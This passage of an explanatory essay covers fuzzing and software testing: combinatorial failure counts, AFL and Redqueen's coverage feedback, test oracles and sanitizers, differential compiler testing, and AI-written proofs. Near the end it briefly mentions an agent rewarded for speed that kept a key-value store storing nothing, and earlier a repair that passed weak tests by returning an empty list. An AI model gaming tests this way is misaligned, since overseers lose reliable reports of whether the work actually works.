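*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* reports that previous studies found failing inputs in blocks and strips more often than at scattered points. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) likewise describes repeated observations that failing inputs cluster in contiguous regions, and Bishop offers experimental and theoretical evidence for such clusters. Clustering alone does not help a blind search, since a hundred scattered inputs are as easy to hit as a hundred neighboring ones. But a mistake in a comparison can affect a wide range of values, which produces both a cluster and a large p. Testers can also exploit clusters by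 spreading out their tests, because the neighbors of an input that worked will probably work too. *Failure Based Testing* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the software-testing conference ICST, describes methods that use the shapes, sizes and number of failure regions to design tests.

There is more direct evidence on how many variables a failure depends on. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions must hold together to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is set to high and the time to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development and compared them with earlier studies:

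- **Medical devices:** Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws in 109 recalls. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.
- **The Mozilla browser and the Apache web server:** One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- **Planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft:** Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of two types of bug in the planner, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

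Across all the software that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed, no failure needed more than six conditions. Flaws in finished products seemed to need more common combinations than flaws in software under development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected the reverse, since the easy flaws should already be gone from finished products. Some famous failures also had simple triggers. The warship USS Yorktown lost its network and was disabled after someone entered a zero in a database field, which made a program divide by zero.

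Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10^20 combinations. If a generator picks every value at random, the chance of hitting a particular flaw depends only on how many inputs must have the right value:

| Inputs that must have the right value | Failure probability p | Chance in 50 trials | Chance in 21.6 million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
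| 1 | 1 in 10 | 99.5% | almost certain |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 39% | almost certain |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | almost certain |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 0.005% | almost certain |

Testers can also cover such combinations deliberately, by packing many of them into each test. According to Kuhn and colleagues, about 20,000 tests chosen this way could cover every set of four values in this example. The same number of random tests would have an 86% chance of including any particular set.

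The evidence behind these counts is limited. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and the others may have been more complicated. The samples also contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so a flaw that needs ten conditions could remain in a program for years without appearing in any database. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, calls the data "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of its six studies used planted errors. A later page, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, states more confidently that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but it offers no guarantee of finding every defect.

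Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. They cite the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed after a complex series of events halted critical processes.

A flaw that depends on few conditions can also have a small p, because each condition may be very narrow. The code that requires the value 780234 has only one condition, but a uniformly random 32-bit number meets it about once in 4.3 billion trials. If a flaw required exact values for two such numbers, a fuzzer running 1,000 random tests a second would take about 585 million years on average to find it, unless it had feedback showing when one of the two was right.

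## How coverage feedback makes rare inputs reachable

If a fuzzer searching for two exact 32-bit numbers could tell when it had the first one right, it could keep that number and then search for the second. This would cut the search from 585 million years to about 100 days. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets this kind of feedback by recording which parts of the program each input runs. It keeps any input that reaches a new part as a starting point for later inputs.

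The best-known tool of this kind is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). The security researcher Michal Zalewski released it in 2013 and formally announced it in *(kind of) new tool* (2014). By then AFL had found security flaws in software that reads images.

### The loop

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out the algorithm roughly as follows:

1. Fill a queue with one or more sample inputs, or with an empty file.
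2. Choose an input from the queue and decide how many variants of it to make.
3. Make a variant by changing the chosen input slightly at random.
4. Run the program on the variant, recording which branches it takes and roughly how often.
5. If the program crashes, save the variant for the testers. If it behaved in a new way, add the variant to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 3 until all the variants are done, then to step 2.

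AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, Zalewski's account of the design, explains what counts as new. When testers compile a program for AFL, the tool adds a few instructions at every branch point and gives each block of code a random number. Whenever the program passes from one block to another, the added instructions combine the two blocks' numbers to pick one of about 65,000 counters and add one to it. Because AFL records transitions between blocks as well as the blocks themselves, it can distinguish a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E from a run through A, B, D, C, E, although both visit the same code.

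AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It therefore treats a loop that runs twice instead of once as new behavior but ignores a change from 47 runs to 48. Without this grouping, the queue would fill with nearly identical inputs. The record is imperfect because two transitions can share a counter by accident. Such collisions affect 0.75% of transitions in a program with 1,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000.

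The changes in step 3 require no knowledge of the file format. AFL first makes a fixed series of changes, such as flipping bits, adding small numbers and inserting values like zero or the largest possible integer. It then makes several random changes at once and splices stored inputs together.

libFuzzer, which belongs to the LLVM compiler project, runs the same loop in a different arrangement. AFL normally uses a fresh process for each input, whereas libFuzzer calls a harness function over and over within a single process. This avoids the cost of starting the program and suits software libraries, but data left over from one input can affect the next. Both tools add little work to each test, so they give up little of the speed that makes random testing competitive.

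Zalewski measured how much the feedback contributes by running AFL on GNU patch, a utility that applies a list of edits (a "diff") to a file. He started with a dummy text file and changed only the rule for keeping inputs:

| Inputs kept | Transitions reached | Most advanced input produced |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 163 | none |
| None (long blind run) | 265 | first four bytes of a diff |
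| Those that reached a new block | 1,130 | an almost valid diff |
| Those that made a new transition | 2,070 | a diff with one group of edits |
| Those with a new transition or count range (AFL) | 2,597 | a diff with four groups of edits |

In a comparable number of cycles, the blind run added 102 transitions to the starting file's 163, while AFL added 2,434. This result comes from one program, tested by the tool's author. The gap was also much smaller in a second experiment, which began with a valid diff and used only the fixed series of changes. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 transitions in that experiment, and AFL reached 2,040. A good sample file already contains much of the structure that a fuzzer would otherwise need feedback to find.

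Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and evolved it to cover as much code as possible. In Zalewski's tests, this greedy approach did little better than blind fuzzing. AFL instead keeps a queue of inputs, often thousands, so it can explore features of a format that could never occur together in one file.

### Four bytes, one at a time

Böhme and colleagues illustrate the gain from coverage feedback with a program that reads four characters and crashes only on the input "bad!". A blind fuzzer that picks four random bytes succeeds once in 256^4 (about 4.3 billion) tries, which takes about 50 days on average at 1,000 tries a second.

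But the program checks one character at a time, and each correct character leads to a new branch. Suppose the fuzzer has stored "bill", whose first character is correct. It makes each variant by picking one of the four characters at random and replacing it with a random byte. The chance of picking the second character is 1 in 4, and the chance of replacing it with "a" is 1 in 256, so producing "ball" takes 1,024 tries on average. The fuzzer then stores "ball" and repeats the process to get the "d". All four stages together take about 4,096 tries, or four seconds. If the fuzzer always changed the right character, it could try all 256 values at each position and finish within 1,024 tries.

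The probability p of triggering the crash changes as the queue grows, so the formula for blind search, 1 − (1 − p)^n, does not describe this process. At the start, p is about one in 4.3 billion. Once the fuzzer has stored an input that begins with "bad", one in 1,024 variants of that input triggers the crash.

The fuzzer must store its progress in a queue, so that a bad change wastes only one try. If it always changed its most recent input instead, then with only the first character right, the next change would spoil that character about one time in four and correct the second one time in 1,024. It would need about 4.3 billion tries on average, no better than blind guessing.

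### Spending tries on rarely visited paths

AFL makes roughly the same number of variants each time it returns to a stored input. If that number is about 65,000, the four-character example takes about 262,000 tries, although 4,096 would be enough on average. AFL also wastes tries on real programs because most variants take the same few paths. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a program file. A tenth of the paths received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each, while 30% received only one. The busy paths are often the ones that reject invalid files.

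Their fuzzer, AFLFast, leaves the random changes alone and alters only which stored inputs come next and how many variants each one gets. Up to a cap, the number of variants is proportional to

2^s / f

where s is how many times the fuzzer has already chosen the stored input and f is how many inputs have taken the same path. A newly stored input therefore gets only a few tries at first. If it keeps coming up, its share doubles each time, but an input on a busy path gets much less.

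In eight 24-hour runs on nm, each starting from an empty file, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL found six of them, taking about seven times as long on average, and never found the other three. A separate team compared the two fuzzers on 150 programs from a contest for automated hacking systems. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average, but in one run AFL exposed four errors that AFLFast missed, and AFLFast exposed seven that AFL missed. Better scheduling was not always enough, since neither fuzzer crashed readelf, size or strings, three tools related to nm, in eight runs of six hours.

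### An image from the word "hello"

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and had it test djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images. The program rejected the file immediately, because a JPEG begins with the bytes 255 and 216. Within about a millisecond, AFL produced a variant with 255 as its first byte. The program still reported that this was not a JPEG, but it had taken a slightly different path through its code, so AFL stored the variant. A later variant also had 216 as its second byte, and the program instead reported that the file ended too early.

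AFL then assembled the other parts of a JPEG, including the tables that a decoder needs to unpack a picture. It produced its first image after about six hours and several hundred million runs on an eight-core machine. The image was blank and gray, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. AFL used it as a new starting point and soon produced a variety of more interesting pictures.

AFL contained no information about images, and Zalewski had not adjusted it for this program. The guidance came from the decoder, which checks a file piece by piece and branches on each result. Programmers write these checks to handle different kinds of file and reject bad ones, but each check an input passes also brings it closer to being a valid file.

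Zalewski calls the experiment an extreme example and not necessarily a practical one, since a tester can usually find a real JPEG to start with. The experiment also measured how far AFL could get into a file format, not how many flaws it could find there.

### When a comparison gives no partial credit

A program can also check for "bad!" by comparing all four bytes at once, as a single 32-bit number. An input with three correct bytes then takes the same branch as an input with none, so the fuzzer has no partial match to store. The expected number of tries goes back up to 4.3 billion, even though the required input is the same.

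Zalewski acknowledges this weakness in his post. He gives the example of a program that compares part of a file with a 14-character password, and he predicts that AFL will have more trouble inventing PNG images than JPEGs. A PNG file begins with a fixed eight-byte signature, which a program can check all at once.

One remedy is to split the comparison of a long value into single-byte comparisons, which restores the partial credit. A tool called laf-intel rewrites programs to do this, but it needs the source code and can split only comparisons that it recognizes. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019), in *REDQUEEN*, found that laf-intel made little progress on the archiving tool ar because ar compares text with a standard function that laf-intel does not handle. Another tool, Steelix, splits comparisons without the source code, but laf-intel ran more than seven times as many tests per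 second.

Redqueen, the fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues built, instead looks at the two values being compared. Suppose a program requires a file to start with "MAGICHDR", and the fuzzer has stored the input "TestSeedInput". Redqueen runs the program once, pausing at each comparison, and finds one between "TestSeed" and "MAGICHDR". It replaces "TestSeed" in the input with "MAGICHDR" and runs the result. A blind search for those eight bytes would take about 1.8 × 10^19 tries, whereas Redqueen needs a handful. It also tries values one higher and one lower, in case the program was checking for "less than" or "greater than", and several common encodings of the value.

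This method relies on finding the compared value in the input, which is hard if the value occurs in many places. The smallest valid image of a Linux ext4 file system is 64 kilobytes and consists mostly of zeros, so a comparison involving a zero could come from more than 60,000 positions. Redqueen first replaces as many bytes as it can with random ones, while keeping the program's path the same. After that, the compared value usually occurs in only a few places.

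Redqueen needs an extra step to get past checksums. A checksum is a number stored in a file that the program recomputes from the rest of the data to detect damage, so almost any random change to the file makes the checksum wrong. Redqueen temporarily disables checks that look like checksum tests and fuzzes the code behind them. When it finds a promising input, it reads the correct checksums from the comparisons, writes them into the file and confirms the result on the original program.

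Aschermann and colleagues tested Redqueen on LAVA-M, a set of standard utilities with planted bugs. In the utility `who`, Redqueen found 2,134 of the 2,136 listed bugs within five hours. In an earlier study on a different machine, an unnamed conventional fuzzer had found none of them. But a LAVA-M bug typically requires part of the input to equal one exact value, and Redqueen is built to find such values.

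A fairer test compares Redqueen with kAFL, the fuzzer it extends. Redqueen reached significantly more code than kAFL in each of eight real programs, over five ten-hour runs per program. It also found 65 new bugs in 18 programs and file-system drivers. LibFuzzer and AFL's successor, AFL++, can now use observed comparison values too.

Observing the values a program compares does not help a fuzzer when the program first applies a cryptographic hash to its input. The fuzzer can read the stored number that the hash must match, but it has no practical way to find an input that produces that number.

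Symbolic execution takes more computation. It treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves equations to find values that lead down a chosen path. Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast with KLEE, a well-known symbolic execution tool, on programs that KLEE's developers had used. KLEE found six of nine known errors faster. AFLFast found five bugs that KLEE missed, and on 50 newer versions of such programs it ran an average of 82% of the lines, against 78% for KLEE. Simple feedback can therefore compete with detailed analysis, although analysis finds some errors faster.

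### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously for free. It runs the coverage-guided fuzzers libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz together with sanitizers. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. It covered 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities.

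Google's *OSS-Fuzz* had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to the latest totals on its page. The service has kept growing, to more than 1,300 projects according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the rate of false alarms near zero.

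These totals show that coverage-guided fuzzing works on much widely used software. They do not show how much of the success is due to the feedback, because Google did not run a blind fuzzer for comparison. The search was also large. At 10 trillion inputs a day for five months, OSS-Fuzz would have tried about 1.5 trillion inputs for each of its first 1,000 bugs. Each test takes little compute, but few other searchers could run that many.

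### Signals and the size of the space

The cost of reaching an edge case depends less on the number of possible inputs than on whether signals mark the path to it. Suppose a flaw requires several conditions, and a random change meets each of them with probability q1, q2 and so on. If the search can detect each condition and keep it, the expected number of tries is the sum

1/q1 + 1/q2 + ... + 1/qk

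If a fuzzer can use coverage feedback to meet the conditions one at a time, the expected number of tries is roughly the sum of the expected tries for each condition. If it can only detect that all the conditions hold at once, the expected number is roughly the product. With three conditions that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the sum is 3,000 and the product is a billion. Adding a fourth such condition raises the sum to 4,000 and the product to a trillion.

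The sum is small only if each step is easy enough to find by chance. Finding two exact 32-bit numbers still takes about 100 days, even with feedback on each, because each guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The feedback must also lead toward the flaw, but coverage only marks new behavior, which may not be closer to a failure. Google points out that a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without triggering its flaw.

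Blind search, as in the Wisconsin experiments, finds only failures that are common among the inputs it tries. AFL and Redqueen also reach inputs that blind search would practically never produce, but they need information about partial progress to do so. An AI agent has this kind of information when it can try part of a plan and observe the result, and a reward that increases gradually with progress could provide it during training. An agent that learns only whether a complete plan worked is like a fuzzer facing a single 32-bit comparison, unless it already knows enough to guess the answer.

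## How a test recognizes a failure

A fuzzer can trigger a flaw thousands of times without reporting it, because it counts a run as a success if nothing visible goes wrong. To find a flaw, a search must both trigger it and recognize that the program misbehaved. Testers call the difficulty of telling right behavior from wrong the *oracle problem*.

Let p be the chance that an input triggers a flaw, and d the chance that the oracle then notices the failure. In n trials of blind search, the expected number of reports is pdn instead of pn, so more searching does not help if d is zero. Suppose one input in 1,000 makes a program write to memory it should not touch, but only one such write in 10,000 causes a crash. A six-hour run of 21.6 million trials triggers the flaw about 21,600 times and causes about two crashes. The chance of reporting the flaw is 88%, the same as for a flaw that is 10,000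 times rarer but always causes a crash.

Early fuzzers checked only for crashes, but an oracle (the part of a test that decides whether a run failed) can apply any rule that a tester can check by observing the run, as Manès, Han and colleagues explain in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018). Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Toolmakers can write a memory-safety check once and apply it to thousands of programs, but only someone who knows what the program is for can write the voting check.

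### Crashes, hangs and silent memory errors

Crashes and hangs are the failures a tester can recognize with the least knowledge of the program, because hardly any program should do either. To detect a hang, the tester only has to choose a time limit, although if the limit is too short, slow programs will be mistaken for hung ones.

Many memory errors cause no visible failure. If a program writes one character past the end of an array, the character may land in unused space or overwrite a value that the program never reads again. In either case the output is correct, and the error stays hidden until the neighboring memory holds a value the program needs.

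AddressSanitizer, which engineers at Google described in 2012, turns many of these silent errors into crashes. It keeps a record called shadow memory, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. Each shadow byte shows how many of those eight bytes the program may currently use. When testers compile a program with AddressSanitizer, the compiler adds a check before reads and writes. The check looks up the shadow byte and stops the program with an error report if the access isn't allowed.

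For example, the UNIX tool tsort set aside 50 characters for each word, regardless of its length. Six shadow bytes would mark the first 48 characters as usable, and a seventh would mark only the first two of the next eight. A write to the 51st position would therefore stop the program immediately, even if it would otherwise have done no visible harm.

AddressSanitizer places forbidden strips of memory between objects, so a program that runs past the end of one object does not land directly in the next. When the program frees a block of memory, AddressSanitizer marks the block as forbidden and delays its reuse, which exposes code that still tries to read it.

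These checks make a program run roughly half as fast, so six hours in the example above would allow only 10.8 million trials. But if the sanitizer caught every bad write, the fuzzer would get about 10,800 reports instead of two. AddressSanitizer misses some errors, such as a write that jumps over the forbidden strip into another object or one that spills from one field of a record into the next, because these writes look legitimate. Other sanitizers check for other faults, such as arithmetic overflow or the use of a value the program never set.

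### Properties that a tester states

A sanitizer cannot detect whether a sorting program sorts correctly, so someone has to state what correct sorting means. In 2000, Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a *property*, a rule that should hold for every input of a certain type, and QuickCheck searches for a counterexample by trying random inputs, 100 by default.

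Suppose a programmer's sorting function drops repeated numbers by mistake. A tester might state that the sorted list always has the same length as the original:

`length (mySort xs) == length xs`

QuickCheck generates random lists for `xs`, and one might be [7, −3, 12, 7, 0, 5]. The function returns five numbers instead of six, so the property fails. Later versions of QuickCheck then *shrink* the counterexample by trying simpler lists and keeping any that still fail. Shrinking can remove −3, 12, 0 and 5, which leaves [7, 7]. Removing one of the sevens makes the failure disappear, and so does replacing only one with a smaller number. QuickCheck therefore reports [7, 7], from which the programmer can easily guess the mistake.

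Checking a property reveals only the failures that violate it. A function that returned its input unchanged would pass the length test. GenProg's faulty repair, which always returned an empty list, passed tests that checked only whether the output was in order. A function that returned the right number of zeros would pass both the length and order tests. To rule out all three, the tester must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

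Writing properties takes time, and language models can now do some of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties and tests them. It found hundreds of potential bugs in popular packages such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, according to Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work. The agent can infer a rule that the developers never intended, so the researchers reviewed each potential bug before reporting it.

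### Comparing compilers with one another

Testers don't need to specify the correct output if they have several programs that do the same job. When two of them give different answers to the same valid input, at least one is wrong. This method is called differential testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor.

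The tool Csmith generates random C programs. Each program does a series of calculations and prints a checksum of the final values of its variables. Csmith's developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. With three or more compilers, the one whose checksum differs from the majority is usually at fault.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. These included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a new release until someone fixes the bug. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. A version of GCC that shipped with the operating system Ubuntu translated a five-line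 function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

The team estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. At least eight of the mistranslations affected people developing other software, who reported them independently.

Differential testing still required a good deal of knowledge about C. The language standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, for which it may choose among several options. For example, if a random program added 1 to the largest signed integer, which C leaves undefined, two correct compilers could produce different results and the comparison would raise a false alarm. Csmith therefore analyzes each program while generating it and adds checks that prevent such operations. The team had to build many of the standard's rules into the 40,000-line generator,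 although they did not have to predict what any program should print.

A comparison also misses any mistake that all the compilers share, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most bugs are in the parts that optimize code, which differ greatly between compilers.

Line coverage would have been a poor guide to the compiler bugs that Csmith found. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%. The existing tests already ran most of the code that Csmith's programs reached, but apparently not with the combinations of language features that triggered the bugs.

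### Random testing of a verified compiler

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers had described C and the processor's instructions mathematically, then proved that the main stages of translation preserve a program's meaning. They used a computer to check the proofs.

Csmith found the usual kinds of mistakes in the parts of CompCert without proofs. Six bugs in the front end, which reads the source code and converts it into a simpler form, made the compiler silently produce wrong programs. One of them affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled function returned false. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the front end.

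Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced instructions that contained the number −44,432, although the field for this number has only 16 bits and cannot hold anything below −32,768. The description omitted this limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such numbers. It did, so these bugs caused a visible error instead of a wrong program. The proofs were valid, but they described a processor that accepted a wider range of numbers than the real one. The team also found a few crashes.

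Csmith found no wrong translations in CompCert's proved optimization stages. These stages correspond to the middle end of other compilers, where the Csmith team found 49 of its 79 GCC bugs and 75 of its 202 LLVM bugs. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler the team had tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, even after about six years of processor time.

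CompCert supports fewer features of C than GCC does, so its success could partly reflect a simpler design. But TCC, a small compiler that does little optimization, had many more bugs than GCC or LLVM, which suggests that simplicity was not enough. The result also covers only the kinds of programs that Csmith could generate, which left out text strings, floating-point numbers and functions that call themselves, among other things.

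In a more recent experiment, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. QuickCheck tests this kind of property on a random sample of inputs, while the proof covers every input below the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

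The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tested lean-zip without knowing that it came with proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using AFL++ and several sanitizers, and completed 105.8 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover:

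- **The archive parser**, which reads the headers of ZIP files, had no proofs. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes of data. The parser believed the header, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.
- **The Lean runtime**, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, could reserve too little memory. It added 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size, and for the largest possible request the sum exceeded the range of a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more than 23 bytes into that space.

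The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly, as proofs in Lean generally do. Crude search tends to find failures in complex software. CompCert and lean-zip are exceptions, but only for what someone had specified and proved, and the same search found bugs just outside those limits.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs of this kind took years of expert work, so they covered very little software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

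The project started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote proofs for 239 of the entry points through which fuzzers feed data to the libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if it fails). Rocq, a proof checker, verified each proof. The work took a few weeks.

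A proof covers all of these inputs, more than 10^150,000,000 of them, so it isn't limited by how many a search can try. But it uses the same oracle as the fuzz test. If a library returns a wrong answer without crashing or violating an assertion, the fuzz test passes and the theorem is still true.

The proofs also leave out several other things:

- **Other ways into the library.** A function that the fuzz test never calls may still have memory errors.
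- **Programs that do several things at once.** The proofs cover only single-threaded programs, so they do not exclude errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks.
- **Other processors.** They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, and a compiler could introduce an error when it translates the same source code for a different processor.
- **Errors in the model.** They assume a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of how Linux behaves, and a mistake in that description could invalidate the guarantee in practice.

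Other researchers are working to extend proofs beyond RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used. That work does not help people choose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing assumptions become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, but the bugs in CompCert and lean-zip support their point.

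The 123 libraries are not a random sample of software. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and some programs needed repairs before a proof was possible. The results show that many libraries can be made free of these particular failures, but they don't show that the original code was free of them.

### Why counts of flaws depend on the oracle

The Csmith study shows how many more bugs a better oracle can catch. Of the 281 bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC and LLVM, 186 crashed the compiler and 95 made it generate wrong code. A tester who ran the same random programs but checked only for compiler crashes would have missed those 95, about a third of the total.

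Even a count of crashes depends on the checks programmers put in their code. To compare versions of GCC and LLVM, Yang and colleagues counted the distinct assertions (internal consistency checks) that failed. LLVM has about one assertion per 100 lines of code and GCC has one per 250, so LLVM could appear to have more bugs even if the two had identical flaws. The crash rate is no safer a measure. Yang and colleagues point out that compiler developers could reduce it to zero by removing all error messages and always reporting success.

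This also affects comparisons over time. When a project adds a sanitizer, the number of known bugs can jump although the software has not changed. A fall in crashes can mean that programmers have fixed their memory errors while other kinds of mistake remain. Drescher (2026), in the talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, describes attention shifting to these other mistakes as memory-safe languages like Rust spread. Drescher's example is site isolation, a browser's separation of websites. A browser can break that separation without making any memory error, so a fuzzer needs an oracle built to detect the break.

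These are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and reports that they rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. In its tests of four ways to find such bugs with language models, the simplest methods worked best. A model may be able to guess an unwritten rule, but someone must still decide whether the guess is right.

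The totals from fuzzing therefore undercount edge cases and overrepresent those with visible symptoms. Search that takes little compute probably reaches more unintended behavior than testers have recorded, although the totals don't show how much more. The key-value store that stored nothing is one edge case they would omit. It returned the right value in every test, so a fuzzer that used those tests as its oracle would have reported no failure, while an agent rewarded for speed had a strong incentive to keep it.

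## Why each new flaw costs more, and how many remain

By 2020 Google was fuzzing its own software and many open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. It had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other programs. Developers fix the bugs that fuzzers report, so the same machines find fewer new ones over time, and the obvious remedy is to add machines. Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much this helps in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*. They found that a modest number of extra machines is enough to find the same flaws sooner, but finding more flaws takes a very large number.

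### The same flaws sooner, or more flaws

Böhme and Falk ran libFuzzer on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, four times each, for six hours per run. They also ran it for six hours at a time, 20 times each, on 25 programs from a Google test suite, all with at least one known vulnerability. They then ran AFL ten times on each of six other programs. Each run lasted 90 days on libxml2, which reads XML files, and four days on the other five. The experiments took more than four years of processor time, over half of it on libxml2.

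Böhme and Falk simulated the larger numbers of machines. To represent eight machines, they divided every recorded time by eight, so that the discoveries of a six-hour run fell within 45 minutes. This treats eight machines as one machine running eight times as fast. Real machines have to share the inputs they store, so they would need more computing than the simulation suggests. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that shared nothing gained little more from running in parallel than 32 blind ones did.

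Each time the number of machines doubled, fuzzing made roughly the same number of additional discoveries. With libFuzzer, this held for crashes, known vulnerabilities and code coverage. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line fitted against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 98% of the variation. If each doubling brings one more flaw, ten more flaws take about 1,000 times as many machines, and twenty more take about a million times as many.

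Repeating a search takes much less computation than finding new flaws. One machine needed almost six hours to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash, and 512 machines would do it in under a minute.

The speed result follows directly from the method, because dividing every time by 512 makes every discovery 512 times faster. The result about additional flaws is a real observation, but it describes how single runs slow down and covers a limited range. For example, the OSS-Fuzz comparison goes up to only eight machines.

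AFL's results were also less regular. The number of stored inputs followed the straight line in three of the six programs and fell below it in the other three. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines would have covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight machines. On libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the run, and the 90-day runs showed two straight phases instead of one.

### Why ten times the trials finds about one more flaw

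Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model of blind random testing. If one input triggers flaw i with probability p_i, the expected number of flaws found in n trials is the sum of the chances of finding each one:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose a program has six flaws, each ten times rarer than the one before:

| Failure probability p | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | 1,000,000 trials |
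|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| **Expected number found** | **0.74** | **1.74** | **2.74** | **3.74** |

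Each tenfold increase in trials moves the same percentages down one row, which adds one flaw to the total. Going from 0.74 flaws to 1.74 takes 9,000 more trials, the next step takes 90,000, and the one after that takes 900,000. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 tests a second finishes a million in 17 minutes. It needs about 28 hours for a 63% chance of finding the sixth flaw, and almost 12 days for the same chance of finding a seventh that is ten times rarer.

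The law holds when the probabilities are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, as they are in the table. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand flaws with probabilities spread this way and got a nearly straight line. Their fuzzing data look similar, so they infer that real flaws have a similar distribution.

The law fails if only one flaw is left or if all flaws are equally rare. If there are a thousand flaws and each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given one, 1,000 trials would find one flaw on average, 10,000 would find ten and 100,000 would find 95. Ten million would find practically all of them.

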